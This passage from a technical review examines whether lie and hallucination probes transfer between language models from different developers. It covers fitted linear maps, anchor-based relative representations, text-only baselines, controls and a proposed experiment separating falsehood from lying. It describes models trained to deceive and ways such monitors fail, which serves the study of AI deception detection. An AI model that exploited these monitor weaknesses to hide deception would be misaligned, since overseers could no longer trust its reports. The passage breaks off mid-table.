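| | TyDiQA | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama → Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| | TyDiQA | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

With alignment, the detector lost between 0.018 and 0.060, a retention of 84% to 95%. This is close to the figures for the linear truth probes, although the detector and the texts are very different.

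The last column reports a rare test of copying a detector unchanged between unrelated models. The copied detector did no better than chance on TyDiQA, as expected, but somewhat better than chance on TruthfulQA. Answer length might explain the TruthfulQA result, since in any model the highest value over many tokens tends to be larger than the highest value over a few.

A detector can get a high AUROC just by recognizing difficult questions, because a model's answers to those are mostly wrong. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by comparing only answers to the same question. The aligned detector's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for detectors trained on the target model, so most of the detector's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones transferred.

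### Whether any of this is lie detection

In all three experiments, a linear map fitted without labels preserved much of a detector's performance in a model from another developer, with the jailbreaking probe the clearest exception. All three also tested the detector on the same kind of data it was trained on. Results within single models show that a detector can do well on such data and still fail on a new kind of lie. None of the experiments changed both the model and the kind of falsehood at once.

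A simpler way to find false answers in a given text is to have Llama read it and use Llama's own probe, which does better on some of these tests. That probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on the same answers where its mapped version in Qwen had 0.87. The safety probes also all worked better in the source model than in Mistral. Mapping a probe makes sense only if the target's activations contain something that the text doesn't reveal, such as that the target believes its own statement is false.

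None of the three experiments tests whether a mapped probe detects lying. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the target model reads true and false answers but asserts nothing. Lee and Kondor's probes detect properties unrelated to truth, such as toxicity. The hallucination detector comes closest, because the target model wrote the wrong answers itself. But its answers were labeled by comparing them with a reference rather than with the model's beliefs, so honest mistakes count as positive examples. Even when the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the prompt gave it no reason to mislead anyone. Under Ren and colleagues' procedure for MASK, such inconsistent answers count as "no belief", so the wrong ones can't be called lies, because a lie has to contradict a belief.

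## Comparing models through shared reference prompts

Researchers have to fit a linear map between two models on thousands of texts, and they need a new map for each pair of models. Relative representations avoid this fitting. The researcher runs the same short list of reference prompts, called anchors, through every model and describes each activation by its similarity to that model's activations for the anchors. A probe trained on these similarities in one model can then score another model's similarities, even if the two models differ in width.

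Some detectors transfer this way with almost no loss, but the evidence for lie detectors is much weaker. The most direct test covers only 24 facts and three small models, and the result reverses for one of the models when honest and deceptive prompts have the same length.

### Similarities in place of coordinates

The method comes from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. They noticed that a network trained several times from scratch on the same data gives its activations different coordinates each time, but that the angles between examples stay nearly the same. They therefore choose *k* anchors and replace the activation h(x) with

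r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(a_k)))

where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) is the cosine similarity. The result, which I will call a code below only for short, always has *k* numbers, and each number refers to the same anchor in every model.

In an invented example with three anchors and two numbers per activation, model B's activations are model A's rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length.

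| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Anchor 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1.6, −1.2) |
| New sentence | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1.2, 1.6) |

In model A every activation has length 1, so the sentence's similarities to the three anchors are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. In model B the similarity to anchor 1 is (−1.2 × 0 + 1.6 × 2) / (2 × 2) = 0.8, and the other two are again 0.6 and 0. The code is (0.8, 0.6, 0) in both models, so a probe with weights (1, −1, 0) scores the sentence 0.2 in both.

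Moschella and colleagues tried this on two sets of word vectors trained on different text, FastText and Word2Vec. Across about 20,000 words, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. When the researchers instead described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words, the average cosine rose to 0.86, and a word's nearest neighbor in the other set was usually the same word.

A linear probe on these codes is still a direction in the target model. If the source model's probe has weights c₁ to c_k, its score in the target is

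Σ c_j cos(h, h(a_j)) = (1/‖h‖) (Σ c_j h(a_j)/‖h(a_j)‖)·h

The sum in the second pair of brackets is a vector in the target's activation space, made from the target's anchor activations and the source's weights. With 48 anchors, this vector must lie in a 48-dimensional part of that space, which has thousands of dimensions. If lies differ from honest answers only in ways that no combination of anchors captures, the probe can't detect them. For classification tasks, Moschella and colleagues recommend taking anchors from every class, which for lie detection would mean including prompts that lead to deceptive answers.

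### When the similarities stay the same

Rotating both activations by Q leaves their cosine unchanged, because (Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u·v. Reflections and uniform scaling don't change it either. A general matrix T makes the dot product uᵀTᵀTv, and the cosines stay the same for all activations only if TᵀT is a multiple of the identity matrix. Relative representations therefore rely on the same strong assumption as a Procrustes map, that the two models' activations have the same geometric shape.

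Doubling only the first number of every activation in model A changes the sentence's code to (0.94, 0.35, −0.58) and raises the probe's score from 0.2 to 0.59. Adding 3 to both numbers of every activation instead changes the code to (0.99, 0.99, 0.97), which makes the sentence look almost equally similar to all three anchors.

Shifts are easy to correct by subtracting each model's average activation first. For uneven stretching, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the cosine with

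s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of the model's activations. If a second model's activations are Tx + c for some invertible T, its covariance is TΣTᵀ, and the two copies of T cancel:

(T(x − μ))ᵀ (TΣTᵀ)⁻¹ T(a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

So this measure stays the same under any invertible linear map with an offset. As with the Fisher discriminant, though, researchers usually have to regularize Σ, which makes the invariance only approximate.

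Svendsen and colleagues tested the measure on sentiment in product reviews, using a separate text model for each of five languages. On French reviews, classifiers trained on the other languages scored 67 to 69 out of 100 with random anchors and cosines. With the new measure and anchors learned from several models, they scored about 92, close to the 94 of a classifier trained on the French model's own activations. The researchers changed both the anchors and the measure, so the gain may not come mainly from the measure. None of the detectors described below uses this measure.

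### Instructed lies in three small models

Nyoma used relative representations to transfer a lie probe between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, which has Llama's architecture but not its weights. Each model answered questions about 24 facts from geography, science and history, once honestly and once in a role-play that called for a wrong answer. Nyoma measured how similar the activations 65% of the way through each model were to those from 48 neutral anchor prompts, and standardized these similarities within each model. Nyoma then trained a logistic-regression probe on one model at a time.

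The mean AUROC in the other two families was 0.933, and the six ordered pairs ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. Nyoma then added a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one form of lie and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a family and 0.821 across families, so changing the model as well as the form of lie lowered the mean AUROC by only about 0.05 more.

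However, both forms of lie involve instructing the model to mislead, and Kumar's probes detected such an instruction even when the model ignored it. A probe could transfer between families and between forms of lie by detecting that instruction. Another of Nyoma's results makes this more plausible. Within Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of at least 0.965 on lies about science at every layer. The earliest layers encode little more than the words themselves, so the probe was probably detecting the prompt's wording in those layers. Nyoma accepts that the shared role-play template could explain that result.

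The role-play prompts are also longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 dropped sharply or reversed, and the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

A score near 0 means the probe rated nearly every honest answer as more deceptive than nearly every lie. If the probe had only been detecting length, matching the lengths should have brought the score to about 0.5. This reversal suggests that the filler itself moved Phi-3's honest activations past those of the lies. Consistent with this, Phi-3's honest and deceptive codes were 0.35 apart after padding, compared with about 0.10 in the other models. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved and proposes a control based on the answer's tokens instead. Even if the filler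 caused the reversal, a lie probe isn't safe to use if meaningless padding can reverse its scores.

With length controlled, the positive evidence comes from one pair of models. The sample is also small, with 24 honest and 24 deceptive answers, so a single AUROC of 0.93 is uncertain by roughly 0.07 either way. Nyoma is the only author, and the paper is inconsistent about how many of the 18 tests that changed the form of lie were statistically significant, reporting 16 in one place and 17 in another.

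### Correct answers in six models

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ran a much larger study, but on correct answers, safety and mathematics instead of lies. To avoid choosing a layer, they join the activations from all L layers into one long vector and measure its angle to the same vector for each anchor:

g(x) = (h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_{L−1}(x))

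R(x) = (∠(g(x), g(a₁)), …, ∠(g(x), g(a_k)))

The number of layers affects only the length of g, so R has *k* numbers in every model. Layers with longer activations contribute more to the angle because Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the activations. Anchored probes that used a single layer at the same relative depth did about as well, so the main benefit of combining layers is convenience.

The trivia and safety tests used two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A probe was trained on each model and applied to the other five. Eight of the 30 ordered pairs are models from the same developer, so the averages include some transfer between related models.

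They also copied ordinary probes unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. These did no better than chance, while anchored probes transferred well between the two models.

On average, transferred probes kept 85% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own anchored probe when detecting unsafe replies, 88% when predicting whether a math solution would be correct, and 91% when identifying the correct answer to a trivia question. These figures use the source model whose probe worked best on the other source models, which can be chosen without labels from the target.

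Results differ greatly between the trivia datasets, which their average doesn't show. The table gives results for the two-choice questions before any source model is chosen. Accuracy is how often the models themselves answered correctly.

| Dataset | Models' accuracy | Target's own probe | Transferred probe | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 96% | 0.994 | 0.992 | 100% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87% | 0.962 | 0.959 | 99% |
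| TruthfulQA | 69% | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% |

Bakker and Louizos trace the loss on TruthfulQA mainly to Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that dataset. Probes from the other models all performed near chance on it, although its own probe worked well. Across models and datasets, probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately. But Llama-3.2-3B doesn't explain the whole loss, because if its AUROC was about 0.50, the average in the other five models was still only about 0.77.

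Another possible explanation for both the loss and the successes is that the transferred probes mostly detect which answer the model is about to choose. The probe reads the activation just before the model answers and predicts which letter, A or B, marks the correct answer. When a model is right 96% of the time, that letter is nearly always the one it is about to choose.

Three of the study's results support this. Probes trained to predict the model's choice transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on these datasets. A probe that used only the chosen letter would have an AUROC about equal to the model's accuracy, which is 0.69 on TruthfulQA, and the transferred probes reached just 0.725. Probes trained on SciQ did as well on TruthfulQA in other models (AUROC 0.745) as in their own (0.740), and slightly better than transferred probes trained on TruthfulQA itself.

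On this reading, whatever the TruthfulQA probe detects beyond the model's choice of answer fails to transfer. That would be a problem for lie detection, because a lying model chooses an answer it believes is false. A simple test would be to score the transferred probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong.

The loss is also larger at a fixed cutoff. At a cutoff where transferred probes wrongly flag 10% of the negative examples, they catch 88% of the positive ones on MMLU but only 37% on TruthfulQA.

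### Models outside the original group

Bakker and Louizos then applied the finished probes to OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which they had not used to choose the trivia and safety probes. The trivia probes transferred well, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.87 on two-choice TruthfulQA, or 80% to 86% retention, much better than in the original group.

Safety probes were less reliable. On Toxic-chat, a set of real user conversations, the AUROC was 0.88 in OLMo, 0.73 in Gemma and 0.67 in GPT-OSS. On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, it was 0.79, 0.63 and 0.58, respectively. The BeaverTails estimates are very imprecise because these models gave unsafe replies to at most 5% of the prompts.

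The clearest failure was in mathematics. A probe for correct solutions, chosen from a separate group of four models, had an AUROC of 0.52 in GPT-OSS. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79, so the information was present in the model, but not along the direction the transferred probe used. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this design may have contributed to the failure, although they can't separate its effect from that of other differences. GPT-OSS gave excellent results on trivia, so success with one property doesn't guarantee success with another.

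Changing the dataset also causes problems. Safety probes trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.65 on Toxic-chat in a new model, while probes trained on Toxic-chat and tested on BeaverTails reached 0.80. The Toxic-chat examples were further from their nearest BeaverTails anchors. Measuring that distance requires no labels, so it could warn a user that the anchors don't cover the new texts, but a short distance doesn't prove that the probe works.

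The anchors don't have to match exactly. In one safety experiment, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match them between models from the distances alone. They recovered only 21% of the matches, yet the probes kept more than 90% of their AUROC. The probes seem to depend on broad groups of similar anchors. Those groups may be enough to recognize a dangerous topic, but an honest answer and a lie in response to the same question may be similar to the same groups.

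### Ten behaviors in five families

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) compared directions from five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. In each model, they computed mean-difference directions for ten properties, including refusal, sycophancy and sentiment. They then described each direction by its cosine similarity to each of 300 anchors, after subtracting the average anchor activation.

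Directions for the same property had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but the average for Gemma was 0.19. Probes also worked less well on Gemma. When Kim and Han trained probes on four families and tested them on the fifth, the average AUROC was 0.74 for Gemma and 0.95 for the others.

The 0.79 is probably somewhat too high, because Kim and Han picked the layer in each model that made the directions agree best. That choice also uses labeled examples from the supposedly unseen model. However, detection worked equally well when they used the same relative depth in every model.

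Gemma's mismatch with the other models may be due to the use of cosines as much as to Gemma itself. Cosines can't handle uneven stretching, which is extreme in the newer Gemma model that Sadeghi and Becker used, yet their fitted maps transferred truth probes into that model well. Kim and Han's Gemma model was also a better source than target, with probes trained on it alone reaching an average AUROC of 0.92 in Mistral. Whitening the activations would show whether the mismatch is mostly due to scale.

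None of the ten properties is lying. The "factual" direction separates exam questions from opinion-survey questions, so its AUROC of 1.00 in the four similar families shows only that those models distinguish the two kinds of question. Gemma's factual direction pointed slightly the opposite way, with cosines of −0.11 to −0.14, but this isn't evidence that Gemma represents truth backwards. Sycophancy is closer to lying and also reached 1.00 in the four families. But the probe reads the prompt before the model replies, so it can't show whether the model gave in to the user.

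### Relations between the tokens of an answer

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokens of an answer with one another instead of with anchors. In its simplest version, the relation between two tokens is the distance between their activations, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the tokens get further apart in the text. *CHORD* uses these relations as weights to average the activations into one list of numbers, then trains a small neural network on that list to detect hallucinations.

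Across five pairs of models, detectors trained on raw activations had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 in the second model, which is about chance. Detectors trained on token relations had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.67. The researchers also took each example's ten nearest neighbors among 5,000 and measured how many were the same in both models. The overlap was 3% to 11% for raw activations and 17% to 30% for token relations, compared with about 0.2% by chance.

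The raw result agrees with the failed copying between Llama and Mistral. The gain from relational features is harder to interpret because they are still averages of activations, and averaging may remove some noise by itself.

The gain is also modest compared with the results of methods that need no training or activations. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, had an AUROC of about 0.63 in the same comparison. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers to a repeated question vary in meaning, reached about 0.75. Adding relations between layers and between parts of each activation brought the transferred detector close to that level. Deng and colleagues then built CHORD, which learns the relations from several source models, and report that it outperforms the existing detectors they tested. CHORD treats honest mistakes as positive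 examples, as the hallucination detector of Sharma and colleagues does.

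## Checking that a transferred probe detects lying

A mapped truth probe can work well in a second model even if that model has no internal signal for lying. In the main test by Sadeghi and Becker, both models process the same true and false answers. A probe could transfer because both models represent some feature of those texts, such as whether a claim is false or the style in which people repeat popular myths.

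In a different test, the target model writes the answers itself, and each answer is labeled honest or a lie according to what the model believes. If Qwen wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its honest answer is false and its lie, "Canberra", is true. Someone who knows geography and sees only the answers would mislabel both. A probe that labels both correctly must be using information about Qwen's beliefs that isn't in the answers.

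### Detectors that read another model's text

Two recent papers test detectors that don't use the activations of the model that wrote the text. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) looked for answers that make claims the supplied documents don't support. A separate model, the observer, reads the documents, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. The probe is a logistic regression on the observer's middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens.

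The probe was trained on 15,090 human-checked answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2. On 2,700 new answers, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on which of four Qwen and Llama models served as the observer. With the largest observer, it ranged from 0.81 on GPT-4's answers to 0.92 on Llama-2-13B's. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02. The probe can therefore check answers from a model whose weights are not public.

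This task is unusually easy for an observer because the documents contain everything needed to judge the answer. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested a harder case, trivia answers without documents. For Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of Qwen3, they trained a detector on each model's own answers, then ran it on the other models' answers. The detectors add a few trained vectors to the model's input, which makes them somewhat more powerful than ordinary probes.

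Each detector usually did best on answers from its own model. But the detector built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, was usually the most accurate regardless of which model wrote the answers. A larger model's knowledge therefore seems to help more than access to the activations of the model that wrote the answers. Even the advantage on a model's own answers may have little to do with that access, because each detector had also been trained on answers from its own model.

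Neither result shows that an observer can detect lies. A model that makes an honest mistake usually lacks the right answer, so its activations may contain little information that a better-informed observer doesn't have. A lying model has information that its answer conceals, so a probe on its own activations could have a much larger advantage over an observer. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't compare their observers with probes on the models that wrote the text, so their study doesn't measure that advantage even for unsupported claims.

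### What the models may share

These results weaken the inference that Llama and Qwen share an internal lie signal if a mapped probe separates true answers from false ones in Qwen. A model that merely reads the answers can separate them too, so the probe may be relying on what Qwen represents when it reads them.

One reply is that the models share a representation of falsehood. A model has to know some geography to recognize that "Paris is in Poland" is false, because the wording alone doesn't show it. If a map fitted on ordinary text carries the distinction between true and false sentences from Llama to Qwen, the two models must encode it in compatible ways. The same representation could also help to catch lies. A lying model writes a sentence that it believes is false, and it may process that sentence much as it would a false sentence written by someone else. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe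 that von Klinski and colleagues trained on plain facts ranked most role-played lies above honest answers.

The reply is right about what such transfers can show, and the finding is substantial for anyone interested in whether neural networks converge on similar representations. But it doesn't support the claim about lying, because a shared direction for false sentences would flag Qwen's honest mistake about Sydney and miss its lie about Canberra.

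The reply also assumes that the probe detects falsehood and not some feature of the wording, which is easy to check.

### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a classifier that sees only simple features of the input. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, and the gap between them is the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

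U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For truth probes, Garg sets the floor with a classifier that counts single words, word pairs and short strings of letters, giving more weight to rarer ones. Its only information about the world comes from the probe's training sentences.

On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, this classifier is close to chance. It correctly labels 46% of the statements about cities, where guessing gives 50%. But on two datasets that compare numbers, it reaches 97% and 99%. A statement such as "Ninety is larger than sixty" is usually true if the first number is high, so a classifier can do well without comparing the two numbers. Even 99% accuracy on those statements would therefore be weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

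Testing on a different dataset makes the comparison more informative because many wording cues don't carry over. The table compares the accuracy of the wording classifier with that of Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probes in two Llama-2 models.

| Training → test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons → Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
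| Cities, plain and negated → negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities → negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the wording doesn't help tell true statements from false ones, yet the probes are nearly perfect, which is strong evidence that they detect more than words. The last two rows are less favorable. The rule "a high first number means true" gives exactly the wrong answer for "smaller than", and the 13B model's probe was wrong almost as often. Training on varied statements seems to matter here too, since both successes came from probes trained on two opposite kinds of statement.

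These probes were tested in the models they came from, so the results don't show that anything beyond wording survives a transfer to another model. The results also concern statements written by researchers, and wording can be much more predictive when models write the text. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a similar word-based classifier separated sycophantic from other answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 to 0.97 in Gemma-3-12B. Activation probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher in Llama and only 0.01 to 0.03 higher in Gemma. By contrast, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier trained on synthetic conversations did much worse than an activation probe on the test datasets.

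### A probe at 0.90 and a text classifier at 0.88

Suppose a probe mapped from Llama detects Qwen's lies with an AUROC of 0.90, and Qwen's own probe reaches 0.96. Measured above chance (0.50), the transferred probe retains 0.40 / 0.46, or 87%, of the performance of Qwen's own probe. But if a word-based classifier trained on Llama's answers reaches 0.88 on Qwen's, the transferred probe achieves (0.90 − 0.88) / (0.96 − 0.88), or 25%, of the improvement that Qwen's own probe makes over that classifier.

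Even that 25% is uncertain. With 200 lies and 200 honest answers, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.03. The right way to compare the two detectors is to resample the same answers many times and compute the difference in AUROC each time. Here, the confidence interval for that difference would probably include zero.

The probe may still detect more than wording, because two detectors can have similar scores and make different errors. One test is to combine the probe's score with the classifier's. If the two scores are normally distributed and independent among lies and among honest answers, the best combination has an AUROC of about 0.96. If the probe responds only to the wording that the classifier already uses, combining them will barely raise the AUROC above 0.90. Another test is to compare lies only with honest answers that have similar classifier scores. A probe that detects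 something else should still separate them.

The classifier has to work under the same conditions as the probe. If it is trained on labeled answers from Qwen while the probe uses labels only from Llama, the comparison favors the classifier.

### Comparing the same kind of token

A transfer test can also go wrong if the two probes read different parts of the conversation. Researchers often choose a token by counting back from the end of the prompt. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) points out that this doesn't work across model families because their chat formats differ. Llama's prompt ends with a header made of an opening marker, the word "assistant" and a closing marker, while Gemma's header is just a marker and the word "model". The third token from the end is therefore the opening marker in Llama, but a token from before the header in Gemma.

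A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which tokens it reads. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of about 0.52 using the last token before the answer, 0.63 to 0.70 using the second-last token of the answer, and 0.73 to 0.80 averaging over the whole answer. Reading different token positions in the two models could therefore look like a failed transfer. It could also create a false success if the position in the target model falls on a word that reveals the instruction to lie.

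The solution is to choose the token by its role, such as the last word of the answer or the marker that closes the model's turn, and to use the same role when fitting the map. Averaging over the answer's tokens also works, though it can weaken a signal that appears in only a few of them.

### When truth and obedience share a label

Jayabahu's main experiment concerns a related problem in the training labels. The prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds reached 1.000.

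With allies, the true value and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so the labels can't determine which one the probe learns. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that learned the answer the task calls for ranks every case backwards. Someone who transferred such a probe and got a score of 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the true value was hidden or missing in the target model.

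The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have just detected a copy of the number in the prompt. To test for copying, Jayabahu ran a version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. But the model in that version lied to rivals only about half the time.

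### Controls

The controls below go roughly from cheap to demanding, and each rules out a different explanation for a good transfer result.

1. **Text-only baseline.** Train a word-based classifier on the source model's labeled texts and test it on the target's. Then let the source model read the target's answers and apply the source probe directly. The first baseline rules out wording, and the second rules out anything a competent reader could notice. Asking the reader for its opinion is too weak a baseline. With one untuned prompt, the observers of Rathmayr and colleagues gave verdicts with an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73, far below the probes on the same models' activations.

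2. **Shuffled pairing.** Refit the map after matching each of the source's activations with the target's activation for a different text. If the probe still works, its success doesn't depend on a correspondence between the two models. The shuffle should mix all topics. Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes kept most of their performance with only about a fifth of the anchors correctly matched, so pairs that still share a topic might be enough.

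3. **Random directions.** Repeat the source probe's training several hundred times with shuffled labels, and transfer each resulting direction. This shows how often a meaningless direction gets a good score by luck. The researcher must decide in advance which end of the scale means "lie". Otherwise an AUROC of 0.10 can pass for a success after flipping the sign.

4. **Untrained target.** Map the probe into a network with the target's architecture and random weights, as in the safety-probe experiment with Qwen and Mistral. This rules out a success that owes nothing to the target's training.

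5. **Matched length and template.** Honest answers and lies should follow the same instructions and have similar lengths, since padding alone broke Nyoma's transfers involving Phi-3. If lengths can't be matched, one can compare answers within narrow length bands. This lowered the AUROC of Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe only from 0.894 to 0.881, although length alone scored 0.664. Matching the instructions matters more. Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value at all, so none of them could be a lie, and probes still separated honest from deceptive instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989. With new instructions and new conversations, it was still 0.66 to 0.95.

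6. **The target's own probe.** *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trains an upper-bound probe on each dataset to estimate the best performance available there. The same probe in the target separates a failed transfer from a lack of usable information. If it works and the transferred one doesn't, as with math solutions in GPT-OSS, the problem lies in the transfer. It has to train on lies as well as honest answers. In one of Jayabahu's tests on Llama, a new probe trained only on honest conversations scored 0.080 on the deceptive ones, while an older probe trained under a different prompt scored 0.986.

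7. **A new kind of lie.** Test on lies that appear neither in the probe's training data nor in the texts used to fit the map. Even without labels, a map fitted on many instructed lies may preserve the contrast between those lies and honest answers and little else. The source probe should pass this test in its own model first, because many probes fail it there. Mrykhin and Malykh's detectors, for example, had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.63 on a new dataset even without a change of model.

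A probe could pass all seven controls and still detect sentences that the target model believes are false, whether or not the model asserts them. Distinguishing such a probe from one that detects lying requires a specially designed test.

### A decisive experiment

The test needs to include honest answers that are false and lies that are true. For example, to test a direction from Llama in Qwen, a researcher could ask Qwen yes-or-no questions several times each in a neutral setting and keep only those it answers consistently. The researcher would then select equal numbers of questions on which Qwen's belief is right and on which it is wrong. The next step would be to give Qwen a reason to mislead the user, without telling it to lie, and collect equal numbers of honest answers and lies for both groups.

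| Qwen's belief | Qwen's answer | The answer is | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | What it believes | True | No |
| Right | The opposite | False | Yes |
| Wrong | What it believes | False | No |
| Wrong | The opposite | True | Yes |

Half of the lies are now true, and half of the honest answers are false. A probe that detects only factual falsehood would have an AUROC near 1 on the first two rows, near 0 on the last two, and 0.5 overall. Llama reading the transcript would get the same scores if it has learned the facts. A probe that detects conflict with Qwen's own beliefs would have a high AUROC on both pairs of rows.

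The lies and honest answers should come from the same prompts, so that the prompt can't reveal the label. The pressure therefore has to be moderate. Jayabahu gives a simple rule for the number of attempts. If the model lies in a share *p* of cases, where *p* is more than half, and the test needs at least *n* honest answers, then

N ≥ n / (1 − p)

With *n* = 25, a model that lies 95% of the time needs about 500 attempts, one that lies 99% of the time needs 2,500, and one that always lies can't be used.

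Jayabahu's letter codes would remove most of the remaining clues from the text. Each prompt assigns two random letters to "yes" and "no", and Qwen replies with one letter. The letter alone doesn't show whether Qwen answered yes or no, or whether it lied. Single-letter lies are artificial, though, so a second round should use ordinary sentences.

The test should also include the same statements presented to Qwen as quotations from someone else. If the probe scores the quotations Qwen disbelieves as high as Qwen's own lies, it detects disbelief rather than lying. It could still be a useful monitor, but it would raise false alarms whenever Qwen quoted a claim it disbelieves.

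The hardest part will be finding enough wrong beliefs that Qwen holds firmly. Popular misconceptions are a good source, but Qwen may be less confident in them than in ordinary facts, so the misconceptions and facts should be matched on how consistently Qwen answers. With 400 lies and 400 honest answers, a probe no better than chance would score between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of experiments. The range is wider if many answers come from the same questions.

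The researchers should fix the probe, the map, the layer and the sign before they look at Qwen's labels, and repeat the test with models from several pairs of developers. If Qwen's own probe fails, the experiment can't show whether a lie signal transfers. If Qwen's own probe works and the transferred one scores 0.5, the two models may still share a representation of falsehood, but the map hasn't carried over a signal for lying. The experiment would support a shared lie signal if the transferred probe worked for both right and wrong beliefs and stayed low when Qwen was only reading. None of the transfer studies discussed so far used this design.

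## Which pairs of models are likely to share an encoding of truth

A truth probe mapped from one model to another can work only if both models encode truth in compatible ways. The best candidates are probably two capable models trained on large amounts of similar text. A shared architecture seems to matter much less. Similar post-training may matter a lot for detecting deliberate lies, but there is little evidence on that.

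These are informed guesses. A proper test would vary one cause at a time and measure how well a lie direction from one model works in another. None of the experiments below does this.

### Four possible causes

Two models whose weights don't come from a common ancestor might encode truth alike for four main reasons. Each reason makes a shared encoding more likely for different pairs.

| Possible cause | Transfer should work best between | Transfer should work worst between |
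|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training text | Models trained on much the same web pages | A model trained on web text and one trained mostly on specialist or synthetic text |
| Similar architecture | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth | Either of these and GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model |
| Size and ability | Two large, accurate models | Pairs that include a small, inaccurate model |
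| Similar post-training | Two chat models trained on similar examples of honest answers and refusals | A base model and a chat model, or two chat models with very different safety training |

These causes are hard to separate in released models, because newer models tend to be more capable, to be trained on more web text and to have more elaborate post-training.

### Measuring how similar two models are

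Most research on this question compares whole sets of activations instead of single directions. A transferred probe can fail even when the two most common similarity measures are both high.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the same texts are spread out in two models. Put each model's activations in a table with one row per text, and subtract each column's average. Calling the tables X and Y,

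CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly scaling either model's activations doesn't change it.

The mutual nearest-neighbor score depends only on which texts are closest to each other in each model, not on how far apart they are. It is the share of a text's *k* closest texts that are the same in both models, averaged over all texts.

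In an invented example, three models represent each statement with two numbers. Each statement also has a paraphrase with almost the same activation.

| Statement | Model A | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about Paris | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| False, about Paris | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| True, about numbers | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) | (3, −1) |
| False, about numbers | (−1, −3) | (1, −3) | (−3, −1) |

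Model A's truth probe reads the first number. The next table compares the other two models with A, using *k* = 1.

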